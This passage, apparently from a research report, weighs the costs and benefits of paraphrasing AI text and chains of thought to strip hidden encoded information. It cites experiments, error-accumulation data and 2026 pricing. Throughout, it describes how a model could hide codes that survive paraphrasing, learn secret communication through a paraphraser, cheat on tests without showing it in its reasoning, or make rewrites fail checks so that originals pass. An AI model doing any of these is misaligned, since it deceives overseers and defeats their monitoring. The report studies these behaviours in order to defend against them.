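| 10 | 100% | 36.6% | 58.2% |
| 11 | 100% | 29.7% | 48.9% |
| 12 | 100% | 33.9% | 40.9% |
| 13 | 100% | 18.7% | 20.9% |
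| 14 | 98.2% | 16.4% | 20.0% |
| 15 | 98.8% | 19.9% | 24.7% |

The average of 81.7% is high mainly because almost half of the problems needed four operations or fewer. The scores at the bottom of the table are close to the roughly 15% a model would get by always answering 0, the most common answer in this set. On problems with 20 to 23 operations, which were harder than any in training, the models trained on irrelevant chains stayed at about 17%, while those trained on correct reasoning scored 58% to 83%.

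Models that wrote irrelevant reasoning also did worse than models that wrote none, which got 87.6% of the problems right. The models therefore solved the easy problems internally, without help from the irrelevant chains, and writing those chains seems to have lowered their accuracy.

A test of paraphrased training therefore needs problems that students can't solve without a chain. MATH meets this requirement on average, given the gap of more than 50 points, but it still includes problems that a student could answer without one. If those made up 40% of the set, a gap of 1.4 points overall would be a gap of 2.3 points on the remaining 60%. Reporting scores separately for the problems that the no-chain student gets wrong would make the test more sensitive.

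Student models can make reasoning errors that the paraphraser did not cause. Even the models trained only on correct reasoning began to write invalid chains as the problems got harder. On problems with 23 operations, 31.6% of their correct answers followed a chain with at least one invalid step. Measuring the errors that paraphrasing introduces therefore requires subtracting the errors a student would make if trained on the original reasoning.

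### When paraphrases make better training text

Paraphrasing can also raise a student's score, as it did with the human-written solutions in *Shape of Thought*. The researchers told Gemma-2-27B-IT, an open-weight chat model, to paraphrase the solutions, keep them correct and add no new details. They then trained smaller models on either the original or the paraphrased solutions. The table gives each student's best MATH-500 and MBPP accuracy during training. MBPP is a set of short programming tasks.

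| Student | Test | Human-written solutions | Paraphrased solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | MATH-500 | 17% | 20% |
| Gemma-2-9B | MATH-500 | 30% | 37% |
| Gemma-2-2B | MBPP | 22% | 28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MBPP | 40% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | MBPP | 28% | 46% |

The paraphrases did better in all five comparisons, although chance could explain the smaller gains. A rise of 3 points on 500 problems is only 15 more correct answers, and the programming test had just 200 tasks. Gemma-2-9B even scored higher when trained on the paraphrases than when trained on correct solutions that the larger model had written from scratch, which gave a score of 34%.

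Paraphrasing lowered the solutions' perplexity from 3.996 to 3.873, which the researchers cite as evidence that the paraphrases were closer to the students' own style. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next words a model is choosing between. A 3% drop seems small for gains of this size, so the paraphraser may also have made the steps clearer or more uniform.

This makes a small gap harder to interpret. If paraphrasing added 4 points by making the Claude chains easier to learn, but removed 5.4 by breaking a code, the net loss would still be 1.4 points. A gain that large is unlikely, because the original chains came from a model built on the student's own base and were probably already close to its style, but the published comparison cannot rule it out. As a control, researchers could paraphrase chains from a model they have good reason to think encodes nothing, and test whether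 a student learns better from the paraphrases than from the originals.

The same work gives an idea of how much paraphraser errors might matter in training. The researchers mixed correct chains written by a model with chains full of invented formulas and false lemmas, then trained Gemma-2-2B on the mixture. Accuracy was 23% with no flawed chains, 18% when a quarter were flawed, 14% at half, 12% at three quarters and 8% when all were flawed. The loss was roughly proportional to the share of flawed chains. At that rate, having 8% of chains this badly flawed would lower accuracy by between 1 and 2 points. A typical paraphraser error spoils only one line, so it should do less harm.

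### Paraphrasing inside reinforcement learning

In all these experiments, the students imitated finished text. A developer could instead use the paraphraser during reinforcement learning, when a reasoning model develops its habits. The source model would answer from the paraphrased chain of thought, and training would make the chains that led to correct answers more likely. The paraphraser itself would stay frozen.

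In this made-up example, the source model could reason in one of three ways, and the figures are the share of problems it would solve.

| Way of reasoning | Without a paraphraser | With a paraphraser |
|---|---|---|
| Plain language | 85% | 84% |
| A private dialect that the paraphraser misreads | 90% | 60% |
| A code that survives the rewrite | 90% | 89% |

Without the paraphraser, training favours the dialect over plain language by 5 points. With it, training favours plain language over the dialect by 24 points, which is the pressure towards ordinary language that Schulz describes. But the code that survives paraphrasing still has a 5-point advantage over plain language, and the reward provides no way to distinguish it from clear writing.

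Such a code could use the content of the chain. For instance, the source model could encode information in which of two cases it considers first, and a paraphraser told to preserve the order of the steps would pass that on. It is unclear whether ordinary training would find such a code, since a partly developed code might bring no reward. Schulz cites an experiment by Mathew and colleagues in which two models, trained to communicate secretly through a paraphraser, succeeded under enough pressure. This shows that models can learn to do so when they are rewarded directly for it.

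Some adaptation to the paraphraser would be harmless. If the paraphraser often drops conditions, the source model might learn to state each condition twice or to put important results in equations, and its score would then recover during training. But a code that survives paraphrasing would also make the score recover, and repetition is a good way to protect such a code.

Schulz suggests training with one paraphraser and deploying with a second that is as different as possible, in the hope that a code suited to the first would not survive the second. If the score dropped after the switch, however, the cause could be either the loss of such a code or the new paraphraser's unfamiliar style. Adding a paraphraser only at deployment would make the unfamiliarity greater, because the model would not have trained on paraphrased reasoning at all.

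A design that Schulz credits to Daniel Kokotajlo uses two models. One writes the chain, a frozen paraphraser produces several versions of it, and the second model answers from only one of them. The first model has no information about which version the second will read, so a code has to survive every paraphrase to be reliable. Both models adapt to the paraphraser during training, but the developer has to train two models and generate several rewrites of each chain.

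A frozen paraphraser could also limit how good the source model becomes. At first, the paraphraser can probably follow everything the source model writes. If the source model later finds a better method that the paraphraser can't restate, that method gets less reward even though it contains no hidden information. The performance loss would then grow during training, and an early measurement would miss it.

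No published study appears to have measured how much accuracy a reasoning model loses when a paraphraser is used during reinforcement learning. Schulz proposes a benchmark that would help, but reports no results. It uses programming tasks where a model can cheat by writing code that passes only the tests it has been shown. The benchmark would measure how much a safeguard slows the model's improvement on hidden tests, and how long training can continue before the model cheats without revealing it in its chain of thought.

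None of these works reports how much computing the paraphrasing takes either, but the amount of rewriting is easy to estimate. For distillation, the developer paraphrases each chain once, and the finished student needs no paraphraser. In reinforcement learning, a source model might go through 10,000 problems three times, attempting each problem 16 times per pass. That produces 480,000 chains to paraphrase, 48 times as many as in the Claude experiment. As with finished answers, a paraphraser as large as the source model roughly doubles the computing needed to generate text. If the source model has learned to depend on the paraphraser, the operator also has to run it on every question after deployment.

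## Where the cost is acceptable and how to lower it

Whether these losses are worth accepting depends on what paraphrasing prevents. An operator should paraphrase a text when the expected harm avoided is greater than the expected loss from wrong or degraded work, plus the cost of computing and delay:

p × r × H > q × W + C + D

On the left, p is the probability that the text carries hidden information that would lead to harm, r is the share of those cases in which paraphrasing prevents the harm, and H is the cost of the harm. On the right, q is the probability that paraphrasing spoils the text, W is the cost of a spoiled text, C is the cost of computing, and D is the cost of waiting. The table applies the rule to two tasks with invented numbers, where D is the cost of five seconds of someone's time at $18 an hour.

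| | General explanation | Contract clause |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of harmful hidden content (p) | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Share prevented (r) | 80% | 80% |
| Cost of the harm (H) | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| **Expected harm avoided** | **$0.04** | **$0.04** |
| Probability of a spoiled text (q) | 1% | 1% |
| Cost of a spoiled text (W) | $0.50 | $5,000 |
| Expected loss from spoiled texts | $0.005 | $50 |
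| Computing (C) | $0.0007 | $0.0007 |
| Delay (D) | $0.025 | $0.025 |
| **Total cost** | **$0.031** | **$50.03** |

Paraphrasing the explanation is worth about a cent more than it costs. Waiting makes up four-fifths of the cost, and a delay of seven seconds would make the cost exceed the benefit. If the operator prepares explanations overnight, when nobody is waiting, the cost falls to 0.6 cents.

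Whether paraphrasing the clause is worthwhile depends on how much a spoiled text costs and how often one occurs. Even if harmful hidden content were a thousand times more likely, paraphrasing would avoid only $40 of expected harm. With the other numbers unchanged, it would be worthwhile only if the paraphraser spoiled fewer than about 1 clause in 350,000.

The hardest input to estimate is p, because nobody has yet observed a production model hiding its reasoning in innocuous-looking text. An operator can instead calculate the value of p at which the two sides are equal:

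p = (q × W + C + D) / (r × H)

This gives about 1 in 1.3 million for the explanation and 1 in 800 for the clause. The operator then only has to judge whether the true probability in each case is higher or lower. The answer still depends on H, which could be far above $50,000 if the source model controls something dangerous.

An operator can estimate r by measuring how much more a text helps a reader who knows the code than it helps an outsider. Anwar and colleagues trained their paraphraser to close this gap, which in their coin puzzle was about 92% of the source model's benefit. An operator could measure success at a harmful task the same way, before and after paraphrasing. This requires a reader known to understand the code, which is easy to arrange only in an experiment.

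### How errors build up over many rewrites

A long agent run may need dozens of rewrites. If each has an error rate of e and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error after k rewrites is

1 − (1 − e)ᵏ

At an error rate of 0.5% per rewrite, the chance of at least one error in 50 rewrites is 1 − 0.995⁵⁰, or about 22%. Keeping that chance below 5% would require an error rate of about 0.1%.

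Errors are not independent if some runs are harder to paraphrase than others. Suppose the paraphraser gets 5% of rewrites wrong in one run in ten and none wrong in the rest. The average error rate is still 0.5%, but only about 9% of runs of 50 rewrites contain an error, and the difficult runs average 2.5 errors each. The formula can also underestimate the share of runs with an error, for example if the error rate rises as the text gets longer.

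Both effects appear in an experiment in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026). Nineteen models edited real documents from 52 professional fields and then tried to reverse each edit, for instance by splitting a ledger into expense categories and merging it again. Each round trip should have restored the original, but after ten, the three strongest models had lost an average of 25% of the content. Most of the loss came from occasional severe failures, in which a document's score fell by at least 10 points in one round trip.

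The third column below applies the independence formula to each model's failure rate in the first round trip.

| Model | Severe failure in first round trip | Expected within ten if independent | Observed within ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.5% | 49% | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.7% | 77% | 49.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.9% | 78% | 55.2% |
| GPT-5 | 14.9% | 80% | 71.5% |

The formula overestimates the share of documents that suffer a severe failure, probably because the difficult documents fail early and the models handle the others well. Scores were also lower on longer documents. After ten round trips, GPT-5.4 scored 91.4% on documents of about 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and 59.9% on documents of about 10,000.

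These edits are much harder than paraphrasing, and newer models have replaced the ones in the table, so the failure rates aren't reliable estimates for a paraphraser. The kind of damage may be more relevant. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest mostly corrupted it, and checking for missing sections or a shorter text would not reveal the corruption.

In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had models paraphrase sentences 15 times in succession. The models soon alternated between two similar wordings, even when the researchers switched models or prompts. In one example, the filibuster, a delaying tactic in the US Senate, stops 51 senators from "steamrolling the opposition". By the seventh round it stops them from "dominating the minority", and that wording returns in the ninth. Later rewrites of a settled text may therefore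 introduce fewer new errors, but they can also preserve an early change of meaning. The possible reduction in errors doesn't extend to an agent that keeps writing new text, because each new step is paraphrased only once.

Factual accuracy can also keep falling with repeated rewriting. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had models translate texts out of English and back 100 times. In one news story, a lorry driver was fined after his load wrote off a car worth £50,000. After ten rounds through Thai, the story was about a bus that received a $50,000 fine, and after 100 rounds it was about a small car that received $50,000 in compensation. When the models rephrased 30 news articles in English, factual accuracy also declined steadily and had not clearly levelled off after 100 rounds. All the models were small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, so current paraphrasers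 should do better.

### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct way to prevent errors in equations, code and quotations is to protect them from the paraphraser. A program can replace each protected span with a placeholder, restore it after the rewrite and check that every character matches. But any information hidden in the span also survives. If a source model can write either a + b or b + a, it could hide ten bits in ten such sums. Sorting the terms by a fixed rule would prevent this, but the model could still hide information in its choice of letters.

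Restricting edits to a small part of a text has a similar drawback. *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (2026) had GPT-5 find the first character at which a chain of thought broke a formatting instruction, leave everything before it unchanged, and change only what was necessary after it. This keeps most of the original wording, which helps when correcting a format but defeats the purpose of a safety paraphrase.

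Deterministic normalisation applies fixed rules, so it takes very little compute and always gives the same output for the same text. The same work used scripts to put text in capitals and remove commas, but needed GPT-5 to translate text or repair badly formed data. Rules can't standardise word choice without a dictionary of safe replacements, and even simple rules can change the meaning. For example, removing the commas from "Tenants, who pay in advance, get a discount" restricts the discount from all tenants to only those who pay in advance.

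An operator can also check each rewrite and return to the original if the rewrite fails. Suppose the paraphraser spoils 2% of texts, and the check catches 80% of those but also rejects 5% of the good rewrites. Only 0.4% of texts are spoiled without anyone noticing, but readers get the original 6.5% of the time, including anything hidden in it. A source model could learn to write text whose paraphrases fail the check. It would be safer to request another paraphrase first and send texts that keep failing to a person.

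Returning to an earlier version is technically easy. *ECHO* (2026), a system for editing presentations, restored a file exactly after 445 edits. Knowing when to do so is harder. *TeXFix-Bench* (2026) found that 13.6% to 18.5% of repaired documents that compiled had lost or altered a material part of their text, depending on the model. Asking a model to compare the texts doesn't fully solve this, because Laban and colleagues found that general similarity scores, including judgements by GPT-5.4, explained at most 25% of the variation in their more detailed scores.

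Checks also take time. *PatchWrite* (2026) limits each edit of a manuscript to one line and accepts it only if the document still compiles. In one test, the system accepted 87.5% of a model's proposed edits, and 91.1% of those fixed the fault, so about 80% of all proposals succeeded. Each call averaged 26.9 seconds, which would be far too long for the explanation in the first table.

One compromise between a strong paraphraser and a trusted one is to have the weaker, more trusted model do all the rewriting and the stronger one only accept or reject the result. That way, the stronger model adds no wording of its own. The weaker model would have to redo any rejected text, because returning to the original would let the stronger model choose which texts are left unparaphrased.

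Better instructions add almost nothing to the cost of running a paraphraser. An operator can tell it to keep every "may", "probably" and "let me check", although the source model's choice among such phrases could carry information. A standard vocabulary would reduce that risk, for example by turning "perhaps", "possibly" and "it could be that" into "may". No published experiment appears to have measured how much performance such instructions recover. Mohamed and colleagues found that stricter instructions preserved more facts in repeated translation, as did a lower temperature, which makes a model's choices less random. But a more predictable paraphraser may also be easier for a source model to plan around.

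Finally, the operator can paraphrase a copy for analysis and use the original for the work. This doesn't reduce performance or delay the user, and the operator can save money by analysing only a sample. But the original still carries any hidden information to its reader, so this method can detect a problem but not prevent it. It suits contracts and other texts where changing a word could do serious harm, as long as an overseer can act on a warning in time.

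### Price and delay in November 2026

Roger and Greenblatt estimated in 2023 that paraphrasing added 5% to the price and 50% to the delay. A cheap paraphraser now adds less to the price. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Libnanews' *Costs of AI* (2026) lists the much smaller GPT-6 Luna at $0.10 and $0.50.

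If a question and its answer are 1,000 tokens each, Astra costs $0.008 for input and $0.040 for output, or $0.048 in total. A context-aware paraphraser reads both texts and writes 1,000 tokens. Using Luna for this would cost $0.0002 for input and $0.0005 for output, which adds $0.0007, or about 1.5%.

| Paraphraser | Input and output price per million tokens | Cost of the rewrite | Added to Astra's price |
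|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 and $0.50 | $0.0007 | 1.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 and $10 | $0.014 | 29% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 and $40 | $0.056 | 117% |

These figures assume that the paraphraser writes no reasoning of its own, and they date quickly. *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026) reports that in June 2026 GPT-5.6 Luna cost $1 and $6, and GPT-5.6 Sol, then the larger model, cost $5 and $30. By the same calculation, paraphrasing would have added 23% at those prices. OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80% in July, and *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Luna's successor was cheaper still when it launched in September.

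Rewriting a chain of thought costs more because the source model has to read the new version. Suppose Astra writes 4,000 tokens of reasoning before the same 1,000-token answer, for a total of $0.208. Having Luna rewrite the reasoning would add $0.0025, or 1.2%, and having Astra read the new version would add $0.032, or 15%.

If writing takes most of the time, the proportional increase in delay is the length of the rewrite divided by the length of everything the source model writes, divided again by how many times faster the paraphraser writes. With equal lengths and the twofold speed of 2023, the increase is 50%. TecAdmin reports that Claude Fable 5.2 has a fast mode with up to 2.5 times the usual output speed at double the price. A paraphraser 2.5 times as fast as its source model would add 40%. If the source model wrote 4,000 tokens of reasoning that nobody rewrote and a 1,000-token answer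 that was paraphrased at the same length, the increase would be (1,000/5,000)/2.5, or 8%.

Paraphrasing each paragraph as soon as it is finished would reduce the wait further. With ten equal paragraphs and no separate reasoning, only the last would still need paraphrasing when the source model stopped, so the wait would fall from 40% to about 4%. But the paraphraser would be working without the later paragraphs, and could choose a term that one of them contradicts.

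### The cost by task

Creative writing has had little attention, but a sample from Roger and Greenblatt shows that paraphrasing can change a story's style without removing a hidden message. The source model hid the message in a children's story as the name of a town, NNOLMH. The paraphrase dropped "Once upon a time" and added words like "majestic" and "fervently", but kept the town's name.

Paraphrasing is more promising for long agent runs. Roger and Greenblatt suggested it for agents that plan and program, where trustworthy visible reasoning may matter most. Often no one is waiting for each step of a long run, but errors also have more chances to accumulate.

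| Task | Main failure | Available check | Has anyone measured the cost? | Reasonable use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General explanation | A lost qualification or altered figure | Comparison with the original by a model or person | Yes, for chatbot answers in 2023 and loan summaries in 2026 | Paraphrase if the delay is short |
| Maths solution | A lost condition or reversed implication | Answer key for the result, expert review for the argument | Yes for final answers, hardly for proofs | Paraphrase the prose and check its conditions |
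| Code | Changed behaviour | Unit tests and differential testing | Only for refactoring, which changes more than wording | Normalise by fixed rules, then test |
| Legal text | A changed duty, exception or defined term | Review by a lawyer | Only for simplified and explained texts | Paraphrase a copy and keep the original in force |
| Creative writing | Lost voice or rhythm | Blind comparison by readers | No, only a prediction that quality would fall | Keep the original |
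| Long agent run | Accumulated errors and lost doubt | Tests during the run and of the final result | For one rewrite per chain of thought, not for repeated rewrites | Paraphrase each new step once, with checks |
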